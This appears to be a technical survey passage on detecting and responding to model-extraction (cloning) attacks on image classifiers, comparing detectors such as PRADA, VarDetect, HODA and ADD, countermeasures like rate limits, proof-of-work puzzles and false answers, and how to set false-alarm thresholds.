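*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measures how far a user's queries are from one another, not how far they are from the domain. It builds on a result in geometry that the distance between two random points in a bounded space, such as a cube, almost follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). Images also occupy a bounded space, because pixel values have a fixed range, so Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between an honest user's images to look roughly normal. A cloner who alters seed images by a fixed step sends many queries at nearly the same distance from an earlier one, which puts a spike in the distribution.

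For each query x, PRADA goes through four steps:

1. The classifier assigns x to a class c.
2. The detector computes the Euclidean distance from x to every earlier query that it has kept for class c, and records the smallest of these distances.
3. If this distance is above a threshold T_c, the detector keeps x for later comparisons. T_c is the average minus one standard deviation of the smallest distances among the queries it has kept, so it mostly skips near-duplicates.
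4. Once it has recorded more than 100 distances, the detector drops any that are more than three standard deviations from the average and tests whether the rest are normal.

The last step uses the Shapiro-Wilk test, whose statistic is

W = (Σᵢ aᵢ d₍ᵢ₎)² / Σᵢ (dᵢ − d̄)²

Here d₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, d̄ is the average distance, and the constants aᵢ come from the values expected in a sorted normal sample. W is close to 1 for a normal sample and lower for other shapes. PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below a threshold δ. Juuti and colleagues tried two other normality tests and chose this one because it separated honest users from attackers most clearly.

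The PRADA tests used two classifiers, one for handwritten digits (MNIST) and one for traffic signs (GTSRB). Thirty simulated honest customers sent 6,000 images each. Some sent images from the same collection as the training data, others sent digits or signs from a different collection, and the rest sent random pixels. The table shows how many queries each attack had sent when PRADA raised the alarm.

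| Classifier and threshold | False alarms | Random pixels, then images near class boundaries | Altered seeds | Altered seeds, random target classes | Altered colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, δ = 0.96 | 0% | 5,560 | 120 | 130 | not tested |
| Signs, δ = 0.87 | 0% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 550 |
| Signs, δ = 0.90 | 0.6% | 5,020 | 430 | missed | 480 |
| Signs, δ = 0.94 | 0.1% (without sequences) | 5,020 | 430 | 440 | 440 |

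The false-alarm rate here is the share of 50-query chunks from honest customers that contain at least one alarm. It looks lower than a per-customer rate would. At 0.6%, an honest customer who sends 6,000 queries, or 120 chunks, has on average 0.7 chunks with an alarm.

The attack that PRADA missed changes each image by a large step, and the resulting distances resemble those between ordinary pictures of signs. A threshold of 0.94 catches the attack but can also flag honest customers. A self-driving car, for example, photographs the same sign repeatedly as it approaches, so its pictures are close together within a sequence and far apart between sequences. Juuti and colleagues simulated this with 207 sequences of 30 pictures, and PRADA raised many false alarms at 0.94. They conclude that PRADA may not be reliable in every setting.

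When PRADA caught attacks that started from seed images, it did so soon after the attacker began altering them, which was after 100 queries on digits and 430 on signs. But the seeds are in-domain images, and their labels can be enough to copy an easy model. On digits, the best clone trained only on the 100 seeds agreed with its victim on 83% of test images, compared with 98% after 102,400 queries. On signs, the best clone trained only on the seeds agreed on 32%, so PRADA caught those attacks before the attacker had a good copy.

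### Where PRADA fails

Natural photographs produce no spike because nobody chose the distances between them. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues tested PRADA on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 500 queries from each user. It caught 94% to 97% of attackers who altered seed images, but only 4.4% of those who sent CIFAR-100 pictures and 1.6% of those who sent Tiny ImageNet pictures. On a CIFAR-100 classifier, it caught none of the attackers who sent natural images, even after 1,000 queries. Its AUROC there was 13% for CIFAR-10 pictures and 28% for Tiny ImageNet pictures, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the distances between these attackers' queries were usually closer to a normal distribution than those between honest users' queries.

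Mei and colleagues also found that PRADA mostly fails on natural images, but their detailed results differ. They measured an AUROC of 86% when CIFAR-10 pictures were used to attack a CIFAR-100 classifier, the same combination that had given 13%. When a flower classifier received pictures of indoor scenes, PRADA caught 82% of attack queries while flagging 5% of honest ones. The papers do not explain the disagreement, but it suggests that PRADA's score on natural images depends on incidental features of the two image collections and of the test. If so, a service could not know in advance whether attack queries would score higher or lower than honest ones.

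PRADA can also miss images that the attacker generates from scratch, at least when they are just random pixels. To show that the detector does not depend on one kind of data, Juuti and colleagues counted customers who sent random pixels as honest, and these customers caused no false alarms even at high thresholds. One attack in the table begins with 5,000 such images, and PRADA raised the alarm only after the attack had moved on to its next stage. This is a weakness for a bird service, because none of its honest customers need labels for random pixels.

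Random pixels alone do not make a good clone. That attack reached only 6% agreement on digits after 102,400 queries, so Juuti and colleagues considered the late alarm unimportant. But the attack by Yuan and colleagues improves its images over many rounds. *D-ADD*, a longer version of the paper by Mei and colleagues, judges PRADA unsuitable against DFME and DFMS, two other attacks that generate their own images, but infers this from tests on natural images. How PRADA would do against the later rounds of such attacks therefore remains unclear.

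### Comparing recent queries with the training data

VarDetect, the detector by Pal and colleagues, measures distance from the domain. It uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image into 32 numbers before restoring it. Training pushes these numbers towards one of two normal distributions that the owner chooses, one centred on 0 for the service's own images and one centred on 5 for out-of-domain images. The owner makes the out-of-domain images by blending training images with random noise, and so does not have to guess what an attacker will send.

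The service keeps the last 100 queries from each user and compares their numbers z with those of the training images, using the maximum mean discrepancy:

MMD = ‖ average of φ(z) over the user's queries − average of φ(z) over the training images ‖

The function φ turns z into a much longer list of features, so the discrepancy reflects differences in spread and shape as well as in average. If φ left z unchanged, only the averages would count, and a user whose queries lay on both sides of the training data could match its average and pass unnoticed. To save computation, VarDetect draws 20 examples from each of the two sets, computes the discrepancy, and averages over 100 such draws. It raises an alarm if this mean exceeds a threshold. Each new query replaces the oldest one, so the comparison always covers the user's most recent queries.

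Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on classifiers for clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. The attackers sent synthetic images, altered seeds or ImageNet photographs. To make the test harder, the researchers trained on only half of the classes and used the other half to simulate a second kind of honest customer, such as one who sends traffic signs missing from the training data. Of the thresholds they tried, only 0.5 worked on all three classifiers, raising an alarm for every attack and for neither kind of honest customer. At 0.25, VarDetect also flagged the honest customers who sent unfamiliar clothing and signs, and at 1.0 it missed the attacks that sent ImageNet photographs to the house-number and traffic-sign classifiers.

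The published table shows only whether an alarm occurred in each case, so it gives no false-alarm rate. In a comparison by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, VarDetect flagged 0.15% of honest users of a CIFAR-10 classifier after 100 queries. It caught every attacker who altered seeds, but only 0.7% of those who sent CIFAR-100 pictures and 17% of those who sent Tiny ImageNet. With 500 queries from each user, detection of the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet attackers rose to 74% and 100%. The 100-query window that Pal and colleagues used therefore seems too short to detect attackers who send natural images that resemble the domain.

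Pal and colleagues also measured how much the attacker had learned before the alarm. They blocked users automatically at a threshold of 0.25. An attacker with ImageNet photographs then got a traffic-sign clone that scored 6.7%, compared with 94.0% without the defence. An attacker who altered seed images of clothing still got a clone that scored 75.5%, compared with 84.7% without the defence, probably because, as with PRADA, the attacker learns a lot from in-domain seeds before sending anything unusual.

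### How soon the classifier settles on an answer

HODA, the detector by Sadeghzadeh and colleagues, measures the hardness of each query using copies of the classifier that the owner saved at regular intervals during training. Every copy labels the query, and the hardness is the number of the first copy after which the label no longer changes. Suppose the bird service has five copies, numbered 0 to 4. If all five label a query "indigo bunting", its hardness is 0. If the first two label it "sparrow" and "grosbeak" and the other three label it "indigo bunting", its hardness is 2.

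Hardness measures distance from the domain only indirectly. Classifiers tend to settle early on images that resemble many of their training images. Most CIFAR-10 test pictures were easy for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, and most became harder for one trained on CIFAR-100. But some in-domain pictures are hard too, such as a blurred bird half hidden by leaves. HODA therefore never judges a query by its own hardness. It counts how many of a user's queries fall at each level and compares this histogram H_u with the average histogram H_n of honest traffic:

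distance = 1 − Cov(H_n, H_u) / (σ_n σ_u)

The fraction is the Pearson correlation between the two histograms, so the distance runs from 0, when they have the same shape, to 2, when they are exact opposites.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of queries in the bird service's honest traffic have hardness 0, and 15%, 10%, 8% and 7% have hardness 1 to 4. A customer with 54%, 18%, 11%, 9% and 8% has a distance of 0.002 from honest traffic. A cloner whose random photographs give 10%, 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% has a distance of 1.79. For a real bird classifier with five copies and 100 queries, Sadeghzadeh and colleagues used a threshold of 0.087. This was the largest distance they found among 40,000 simulated honest runs.

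The main test simulated 10,000 honest users and 10,000 attackers for each type of attack. The table shows the share of attackers that HODA caught when the queries were natural images. In every case, HODA flagged 0.01% or 0.02% of honest users.

| Classifier | Attack images | 11 copies, 50 queries | 11 copies, 100 queries | 5 copies, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 99.9% | 100% | 93.8% |
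| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 90.7% | 100% | 97.1% |
| Bird species | ImageNet | 97.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Everyday objects (Caltech) | ImageNet | 99.98% | 100% | 99.9% |

The last row is the best evidence here for judging users rather than single queries. Every per-query method that Atli and colleagues tried failed on Caltech. HODA still detected every attacker after 100 queries, because their overall mix of easy and hard pictures differed from that of ordinary users. This fits the estimate that even a poor filter's flags would separate the two groups over 100 queries.

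As in the test by Atli and colleagues, however, the honest queries were the classifier's own test images. In another test, honest users sent the CIFAR-10 classifier pictures of the same kinds of objects from a different collection, STL-10. HODA flagged 5.27% of these users, compared with 0.02% of the original honest users. More queries cannot average out a consistent mistake like this. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues note that raising the threshold from 0.154 to 0.25 would remove nearly all of these false alarms and miss almost no extra attackers. But an owner who had tested only on the original images would have had no reason to raise it.

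The published algorithm compares the histograms only once, when a user reaches the set number of queries. To keep monitoring its customers, a service would have to start a new histogram from time to time.

### Comparing features class by class

Mei and colleagues call their detector ADD and the complete defence, including its response to flagged users, D-ADD. Like the Mahalanobis score, ADD measures distance from the domain with the classifier's features, but the owner stores a separate covariance Σ_c for each class c as well as the average μ_c. For each account, the service keeps a sliding window with the features of the last N queries and groups them by the class that the classifier gave them. If the group for class c has n_c queries, with average μ̂_c and covariance Σ̂_c, the detector computes the squared Fréchet distance between the two normal distributions:

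d_c = ‖μ_c − μ̂_c‖² + tr(Σ_c + Σ̂_c − 2(Σ_c Σ̂_c)^½)

The score for the window is the weighted sum over the classes that appear in it:

S = Σ_c (n_c / N) · d_c

With a single feature, d_c would be the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. Suppose training pictures of indigo buntings have an average of 10 on this feature and a standard deviation of 2. If the "buntings" in a user's window have an average of 13 and a standard deviation of 1, then d_c = 3² + 1² = 10.

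Grouping queries by class protects specialised customers. Someone who photographs only ducks sends a mix of birds very different from the mix in the training data, so a single comparison across all classes would make this customer look suspicious. ADD compares their ducks only with the ducks in the training data. When Mei and colleagues removed the grouping, the detector did badly on honest users whose queries covered only a few classes.

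When the window is small and there are many classes, S is little more than an average of per-query distance scores, and comparing spreads contributes almost nothing. A window of 32 queries to a 100-class model, for example, usually holds only one or a few queries for each class that appears. If a single query counts as having no spread, d_c for a class with one query is that query's squared distance from the class average plus a constant for the class.

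A new account's window starts full of random training images so that the first few queries do not set off an alarm. The user's queries gradually replace these images, and none are left after N queries. The papers do not report how many queries an attacker had sent when the alarm came. However, their tests use windows that contain only attack queries or only honest ones, so the figures apply after N queries at the latest.

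*D-ADD* adds an adjustment for honest customers whose pictures differ from the training data in background or resolution. It moves the features f(x) of each query towards the class averages, weighted by the classifier's probabilities p_c:

f_new(x) = (1 − α) f(x) + α Σ_c p_c μ_c

If the classifier gives "bunting" a probability near 1, the picture's features move towards the bunting average. If it spreads the probability over several classes, the features move towards a mixture of those classes' averages and stay relatively far from each of them. The coefficient α sets how far the features move. *D-ADD* finds values between 0.3 and 0.7 reasonable in most cases and calls the adjusted detector ADD+.

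The table gives the detection rate for attack queries when the threshold flags 5% of honest queries. Window lengths are in brackets. Softmax scores each query separately.

| Classifier | Honest queries | Attack queries | Softmax | ADD | ADD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | MNIST | Clothing | 94.7% | 100% (8) | 100% (16) |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 65.5% | 100% (8) | 99.97% (16) |
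| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 39.9% | 88.9% (256) | 95.2% (32) |
| Flowers | Flowers | Indoor scenes | 48.8% | 100% (32) | 100% (32) |
| Digits (MNIST) | Another digit collection | Clothing | 43.2% | 92.0% (16) | 98.0% (16) |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 | 42.2% | 98.9% (16) | 94.3% (16) |

The adjustment helps most on CIFAR-100, where it improves detection even with a window an eighth as long. It also helps on digits from another collection. In the last row, however, the rate of missed attack queries rises from 1.1% to 5.7% with the same window. This may be because many CIFAR-100 pictures resemble a CIFAR-10 class closely enough for the classifier to be confident about them, so the adjustment also moves the attacker's features towards the domain.

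The comparison with softmax does not show how much of ADD's advantage comes from its distance measure, because any score improves when a detector averages it over several queries. If the scores are roughly normal and independent, averaging N of them raises an AUROC of A to

A_N = Φ(√N · Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the CIFAR-10 classifier, softmax had an AUROC of 89% for single queries, so an average of eight should reach more than 99.9%, about as good as ADD. On a clothing classifier that received handwritten digits, softmax managed only 60%, and an average of eight would reach about 76%. ADD separated the two perfectly there with a window of eight, so in that case its distance measure must have contributed a good deal. A direct test against averaged softmax scores would settle how often the more complicated measure is worth having.

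### What the service has to store and compute

| Detector | What it measures | Data stored per user | Extra work per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | Distances among the user's own queries | Many of the images they sent | Comparison with the stored images |
| VarDetect | Distance from the domain | 32 numbers for each of the last 100 queries | One run of the encoder and the discrepancy calculation |
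| HODA | Hardness, an indirect sign of distance from the domain | 5 or 11 counts | 5 or 11 runs of the classifier |
| ADD | Distance from the domain | Features of the last 8 to 256 queries | Averages, covariances and distances |

PRADA needs the most storage. Juuti and colleagues estimated that each customer who had sent 6,000 queries would take up 1 to 2 megabytes on digits and about 30 on traffic signs. They considered this acceptable for a service with a few hundred customers at a time. In ADD, a window of 64 queries takes up 64 kilobytes if each query has 256 features, so one gigabyte is enough for about 16,000 accounts. Storing customers' images may also raise privacy concerns that storing a few counts would not.

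Sadeghzadeh and colleagues timed three of the detectors on users who had sent 500 queries. PRADA took 0.47 seconds, VarDetect 0.01 and HODA 0.001, but HODA's time excludes its extra runs of the classifier, which they list separately. Those runs use saved copies of the classifier that can run in parallel, so customers need not wait longer for an answer. The service must still do up to eleven times as much computation on every query, including those from honest customers.

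## What happens to a user who is flagged?

Some users flagged for suspected cloning are honest customers with unusual pictures, so the service needs a response that hinders cloners a lot without inconveniencing honest customers much. It can limit the user's queries, require the user to do some computing for each answer, give less informative or false answers, ask for identification, or close the account.

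### Limits on number and speed

The simplest limit is a quota, such as 50 flagged queries per account per day. Once a user reaches it, the service refuses further queries until midnight. A user who reaches the quota at noon is therefore locked out for half a day, but the midnight reset also allows a user to send 50 flagged queries just before midnight and 50 more just after.

A token bucket avoids both problems. Each account has a bucket that holds at most b tokens (the burst size) and gains r tokens per hour (the refill rate). Every flagged query uses one token, and when the bucket is empty, the account has to wait for the next token. In t hours, a user can therefore send at most b + rt flagged queries.

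Suppose the bird service sets b = 50 and r = 2, which adds 48 tokens a day. Its filter flags 7% of ordinary queries and 93% of out-of-domain ones. A customer who uploads 500 bird pictures every morning gets about 35 flags, which a full bucket covers, and the tokens return by the next day. A cloner with 60,000 random photographs would get about 55,800 flags. The first 50 flagged queries would go through at once, and the rest would take more than three years.

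A museum with 20,000 bird photographs would get 1,400 flags and wait four weeks. The service could also add a tenth of a token for every query, flagged or not. The museum would then earn 2,000 tokens and spend 1,400. An attacker could also earn tokens by sending ordinary bird pictures, but would need about 28 of these pictures for each random photograph.

The service can also delay each answer. Someone who uploads one picture hardly notices a wait of ten seconds, but 60,000 such waits add up to about a week. The delay only works if the service also limits how many queries an account can have waiting at once.

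### Making users compute before they read an answer

*Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the service withhold its answer until the user's computer has solved a puzzle. The puzzle becomes harder as the user's queries extract more information.

The puzzle comes from Hashcash, a scheme that Bitcoin also uses. The service sends a string of characters, and the user's computer looks for a suffix to add to it. A hash function turns the combined string into a number that looks random, and the suffix is a solution if this number begins with k zero bits. The only practical method is trial and error, which takes 2ᵏ attempts on average, but the service can check a solution with a single hash. The original Hashcash counted zeros in hexadecimal, where each extra zero multiplies the expected work by 16. Dziedzic and colleagues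 switched to binary for finer control, since each extra zero bit only doubles it.

To measure how much information a query extracts, the service divides its training data among 50 or 250 separate classifiers, called teachers, and lets them vote on the query. If nearly all of them agree, the answer depends little on any one part of the training data and gives little away. The measure is based on the probability that random noise with standard deviation σ, added to the votes, would change the winner. The service estimates it as

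½ Σ erfc((n* − nᵢ) / 2σ)

where n* is the number of votes for the winning class, nᵢ is the number for another class i, the sum runs over all the other classes, and erfc is a function that falls from 1 towards 0 as its input rises from 0. Suppose there are 50 teachers and σ = 2. A vote of 48 to 2 gives practically zero. A vote of 20 to 18, with the other 12 votes going to a third class, gives about 0.24. Teachers tend to disagree about unfamiliar images, so the resulting "privacy cost" is also an indirect measure of distance from the domain. The teachers only set the price of a query, and the user still gets the original model's answer.

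The service adds up each user's privacy costs, so it stores only one number per account. It uses past honest traffic to predict the total for the same number of queries, then takes the absolute difference x between the actual and predicted totals. It sets a puzzle meant to take time proportional to aˣ. Dziedzic and colleagues set a = 1.0075 so that an ordinary user's total time would at most double. Because x is an absolute difference, customers whose pictures are unusually easy also get harder puzzles, which seems unnecessary.

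The table shows some of their results for classifiers of handwritten digits, house numbers and the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

| Classifier | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Increase | Clone's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 10,000 from an honest user | 74 seconds | 84 seconds | 1.1 times | – |
| Digits | 10,000 ImageNet photographs | 74 seconds | 5.9 hours | 289 times | 98.7% |
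| House numbers | 24,000 ImageNet photographs | 14 minutes | 9.3 hours | 40 times | 92.5% |
| House numbers | 2 million synthetic images | 19 hours | 3.8 days | 4.8 times | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 9,000 from an honest user | 2.5 minutes | 3.0 minutes | 1.2 times | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 CIFAR-100 pictures | 8.2 minutes | 23.9 hours | 174 times | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 million synthetic images | 3.7 days | 34 days | 9.2 times | 87.2% |
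| CIFAR-10 | 8,000 in-domain pictures | 2.2 minutes | 2.7 minutes | 1.2 times | 91.7% |

The paper's summary gives an increase of up to 100 times for attackers and up to twice for ordinary users. In the table, the increase for attacks with out-of-domain images ranged from about 5 to 289 times, and honest users waited at most 23% longer. The synthetic attack on CIFAR-10 needed only about 0.13 seconds of puzzle time per query, compared with 2.9 seconds for the CIFAR-100 pictures, although its privacy cost per query was slightly higher. This does not fit the idea that puzzle time should rise with the information extracted, possibly because the service sets puzzles for batches of queries, and the batches may have differed in size.

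The hours in the table matter more than the multiples, because a 24-hour wait for a clone with 87.8% accuracy is unlikely to deter a determined competitor, who could also spread the puzzles over several computers. An owner can increase a, but this also lengthens the wait for honest customers whose costs differ from the prediction. The cloner with in-domain pictures waited no longer than an honest user and got the best clone of the CIFAR-10 classifier.

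Dziedzic and colleagues also tested attackers who choose queries with a low privacy cost. This usually made the clone less accurate or saved little time. But in one test on house numbers, an attacker who knew the exact privacy cost of every ImageNet photograph got a clone with 88.3% accuracy in 254 seconds, about the same time as an honest user. A real attacker would not normally know these values, because calculating them requires the service's training data.

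The defence also makes more work for the owner. Answering 64 queries and calculating their privacy cost took 1.0 second on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 seconds on house numbers, compared with 0.25 seconds for the answers alone. Users with slower computers wait longer, and the puzzles use electricity. Dziedzic and colleagues suggest that a special processor could instead certify that a user has waited for a set time, but not every user has one.

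### Coarser answers

The service can also give a suspected cloner correct answers without the probabilities. How much this harms the clone is uncertain. It lowered the accuracy of Atli and colleagues' clone of a bird classifier by about 37 points. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test in *QUEEN* with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and their clone's accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 73.1%. Their clone was much more accurate to begin with, so differences in how the two groups trained their clones may explain part of the gap.

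Rounding the probabilities to one decimal place had almost no effect, leaving the clone at 79.9%. Even when the service gave only the top class, an attacker who averaged the answers to several versions of each photograph reached 76.5%, though this takes more queries. An owner therefore cannot rely on coarser answers alone. Coarser answers matter little to customers who only want a bird's name, but they do more harm to those who use the probabilities to decide which pictures an expert should check.

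### False answers

*Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2020) describes a defence meant to spoil the transfer set. The defence gives correct answers to in-domain queries and false ones to out-of-domain queries. It classifies each query separately, so it needs no record of the user.

The owner trains two models. The first is the ordinary classifier f, trained with outlier exposure so that it is less confident about outsiders. The second, g, learns to give false answers. Its training loss on an image with correct class y is

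−log(1 − g_y(x))

which is lowest when g gives the correct class a probability of zero. The service mixes the two models' probabilities:

answer = (1 − α) f(x) + α g(x), with α = 1 / (1 + exp(1000(p − τ)))

Here p is the highest probability in f(x) and τ is the detector's threshold. The factor of 1,000 makes the mixture act almost like a switch. If τ is 0.50, the answer is more than 99.99% from f at p = 0.51 and more than 99.99% from g at p = 0.49.

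Kariyappa and Qureshi tested Adaptive Misinformation on classifiers for digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 images and 17 kinds of flower. They report that it reduced clone accuracy by up to 40% while reducing accuracy for honest users by less than 0.5%. They also compared it with Prediction Poisoning, an earlier defence that distorts everyone's answers. Both defences were set so that the flower classifier was about 91% accurate for honest users, down from 98.2% without a defence. With ImageNet photographs as queries, the flower clone reached 63.6% accuracy under Prediction Poisoning and 14.3% under Adaptive Misinformation. The 14.3% result therefore came with a loss of about seven points for honest users, far more than the headline 0.5%.

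Distorting the true answer works less well than replacing it because the distorted version still reveals something about it. When Kariyappa and Qureshi increased the distortion in Prediction Poisoning until the service's own accuracy fell to zero, clones of the digit and flower classifiers still scored close to 50%. Adaptive Misinformation had a smaller advantage against attackers who altered seed images and trained only on the top class of each answer, doing about as well as Prediction Poisoning or slightly better.

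Chen and colleagues later got much weaker results for Adaptive Misinformation. On a bird classifier, it reduced the clone's accuracy only from 80.8% to 77.1%, and the service's own accuracy fell by 2.2 points. They had set the threshold τ at 0.3 to protect honest users, so any out-of-domain photograph with a top probability above 30% still got a true answer. They also used house numbers as the out-of-domain images for training the CIFAR-10 classifier, while Kariyappa and Qureshi had used ImageNet photographs, which are more like what attackers send. The protection therefore seems to depend heavily on the detector and its threshold.

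The answers can also reveal the defence. If true answers are more confident than false ones, an attacker can discard the low-confidence ones. Kariyappa and Qureshi reply that the attacker would then have few usable answers and need many more queries, and that a service could blacklist anyone who sends so many out-of-domain queries. They also suggest adjusting the probabilities so that true and false answers look equally confident.

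*QUEEN*, the defence that Chen and colleagues propose, watches for queries that resemble typical training images. For each class, it estimates how much of the region around the average training image the queries have covered. Once this passes a threshold, further queries in that region get answers meant to make the clone worse. If the true probabilities are y and the clone's current probabilities are roughly ŷ, which the service estimates with its own imitation clones, the false answer is as close as possible to

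2ŷ − y

If the clone gives "bunting" 0.6 and the correct value is 0.8, the service returns 0.4. Training then pushes the clone down from 0.6 instead of up. A bird clone trained directly on these answers was 0.5% accurate, no better than guessing among 200 species. But attackers who tried to recover the true answers reached up to 70.2%, and using only the top class from each answer gave 69.9%. Against the best attack, *QUEEN* reduced clone accuracy by about 11 points. It also lowered the service's own accuracy by 1.7 points.

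Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) lists three methods, ADS, DOGe and Trace Rewriting, that change a model's responses to make them less useful for training a copy. *Let Them Steal* (2026) notes that stronger distortion harms ordinary users more, which makes such defences hard to use where quality matters.

### Where false answers are unacceptable

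In medicine, an out-of-domain query may be a scan of a patient with a rare disease, or one from an unfamiliar machine. The classifier would normally show low confidence, which prompts the doctor to look more closely. Adaptive Misinformation would replace the classifier's answer with one from a model trained to avoid the correct diagnosis, possibly with high confidence. Kariyappa and Qureshi say that their defence is unsuitable where users rely on confidence scores. A small average loss of accuracy does not make it safe, because that figure leaves out patients who get a deliberately false result on scans the classifier would have got wrong anyway.

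Malware detection has a similar problem, because new malware often differs from the programs a detector was trained on. A defence against out-of-domain queries could therefore call a dangerous file harmless. Atli and colleagues warn that false answers may be unacceptable in malware detection, though they are discussing a different defence, which occasionally gives false answers to mark any clone.

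In both medicine and security, the service can openly refuse to classify an unfamiliar input. A cloner then gets no label, and a doctor or security analyst knows to check the case another way. Even a delay could be dangerous in an emergency, so a hospital would probably need an account without automatic throttling.

### Identity checks and suspension

Before suspending an account, the service can ask who is using it and why. Asking doesn't directly hinder cloning, but a cloner may not want to answer, while a museum can explain why it submitted 20,000 photographs. The service can then raise the museum's limit. Suspending an account stops further answers, but the attacker keeps the transfer set, which is the queries and answers collected so far. If the model is easy to clone, as in the PRADA tests on digits, even a quick suspension can come too late to prevent it.

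Providers of large language models also ban accounts and restrict who can open them. These measures work less well against someone with many accounts. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) notes that most deployed defences examine one account at a time, although a service could throttle accounts at random times and check whether other accounts take over their work.

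### Comparing the responses

| Response | Effect on a wrongly flagged user | Effect on the clone | What the attacker can learn | Can the service undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota, token bucket or delay | Waits, especially with many queries | Slower to build, but its labels are correct | The limit, by reaching it | Yes, except for lost time |
| Proof of work | Spends computing time and electricity | Costs more, but its labels are correct | That its queries are becoming more expensive | Yes, by resetting the total |
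| Coarser answers | Loses confidence scores and second choices | Loses between 1 and 37 points of accuracy in the tests | That the probabilities are missing | Yes, by sending the full answers later |
| False answers | Gets wrong results without knowing | Anything from guessing to almost no harm | Little, if the false answers look normal | Not once the user has acted on them |
| Identity check | Loses time and some privacy | None directly | That the account looks suspicious | Mostly |
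| Suspension | Loses the service | Gets no more labels, but keeps the earlier ones | Roughly how many queries set off the alarm | Yes, though the interruption may be costly |

If an attacker can easily notice how the service responds to a flag, an honest user can notice too, and complain. A customer who hits a limit can contact the service, which may then discover that its detector wrongly flags images from a certain camera. False answers give the attacker less information, but an honest customer who receives them has no reason to complain, so the service may never learn of its mistake. This is a good reason to start with a limit, which the service can lift at any time.

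### Is a delay worth having?

Atli and colleagues object that rate limits and authentication make a service less useful to honest customers and only slow an attack. They also consider charging customers upfront for more than 100,000 queries, which would make it expensive to open many accounts but exclude people who cannot afford the fee. At the one to two dollars per thousand queries quoted in *Knockoff Nets*, this would cost $100 to $200 per account, which is a real obstacle for a student but a small one for a company that wants a valuable model.

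Cloning only makes sense if it is cheaper and faster than building a model honestly. Dziedzic and colleagues therefore aim to raise the attacker's cost. Zhao and colleagues describe access control as a practical option that has to balance security with usability. If the owner replaces the model every year, delaying the attacker by three years may be as good as prevention, but a delay of one day probably changes very little.

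The objection is strongest when the detector cannot tell the two kinds of user apart. On birds, the filter flags a cloner's queries about 13 times as often as an honest customer's, so a limit on flagged queries slows the cloner far more. On Caltech, the same limit would slow a cloner only about 1.4 times as much as an honest customer who sends the same number of pictures. If the cloner has in-domain data, only a limit on all queries still works, and it slows honest customers just as much.

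A limit can still help during the early period that Wen and colleagues warn about, before a detector has received enough queries to respond. If a new account can send only 100 queries on its first day, a detector such as HODA can assess the account before the user collects thousands of answers. The museum would have to wait a day to upload the rest of its photographs.

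## How are false alarms kept rare?

Before a service restricts anyone, it has to decide how many flags in a day count as too many. Suppose every customer of the bird service sends 500 pictures a day. The filter flags 7% of ordinary queries, so an honest customer gets 35 flags on an average day. If the filter's mistakes are independent, the chance that an honest customer gets k or more flags is

P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(500, j) · 0.07ʲ · 0.93⁵⁰⁰⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to 500

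The service will accept one false alarm in 10,000 customer-days. The chance of 58 or more flags is slightly too high, at 1.28 in 10,000, and the chance of 59 or more is 0.71 in 10,000, so the service raises the alarm at 59 flags. A cloner who sends 500 random photographs gets about 465 flags.

At a rate of one in 10,000, a service with a million customers would get 100 false alarms a day. If ten of the customers are cloners and the service catches them all, only 10 of its 110 alarms are right, or 9%. (At exactly 59 flags, it would get 71 false alarms, and 12% of its alarms would be right.) As with single queries, most alarms are wrong because cloners are so rare.

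If chance were the only cause of false alarms, raising the threshold from 59 flags to 63 would cut them to five or six a day, and about two thirds of all alarms would be correct.

### Customers differ from one another

The calculation assumes that the filter flags 7% of every honest customer's pictures, but real customers use different cameras and photograph different birds, so their flag rates can differ. Suppose the filter flags 15% of the pictures from a customer who uses a scratched telescope. This customer gets 75 flags on an average day and reaches the threshold of 59 on 98% of days. Even at a threshold of 63, the alarm goes off on 94% of days. A customer with a flag rate of 10% would reach 59 flags on about one day in ten.

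A few such customers are enough to overwhelm the service with false alarms. If one customer in 1,000 has a flag rate of 15%, these customers set off about 980 false alarms a day, while chance produces about 70 among everyone else. Fewer than 1% of alarms would then be caused by a cloner.

If p is a customer's own flag rate and n is the number of queries, the variance of the daily count across customers is

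Var(X) = n · E[p(1 − p)] + n² · Var(p)

The first term comes from chance and the second from differences between customers. If every customer has the same 7% flag rate, the standard deviation of the count over 500 queries is 5.7 flags. If flag rates vary between customers with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the standard deviation of the count doubles to 11.5. A threshold of 59 is then about two standard deviations above the average instead of four. The second term also grows faster with n, so judging customers on more queries makes these differences matter more and chance matter less.

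The service could raise the threshold for everyone to 107 flags, the level at which the telescope owner also has less than one false alarm in 10,000 days. But a cloner who hides random photographs among ordinary bird pictures could then send about 84 of those photographs a day before the average count reached the threshold, compared with 28 at a threshold of 59.

### Setting the threshold from real customers

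A service can set its threshold from past traffic instead of the binomial formula, but the result depends on how it samples that traffic. If it builds artificial customers by drawing 500 queries at random from everyone's traffic, each one combines pictures from hundreds of people, so nearly all of them have a flag rate close to 7%. The threshold again comes out near 59. If the service instead uses real customers' daily counts of flagged queries, the telescope owner's count raises the threshold.

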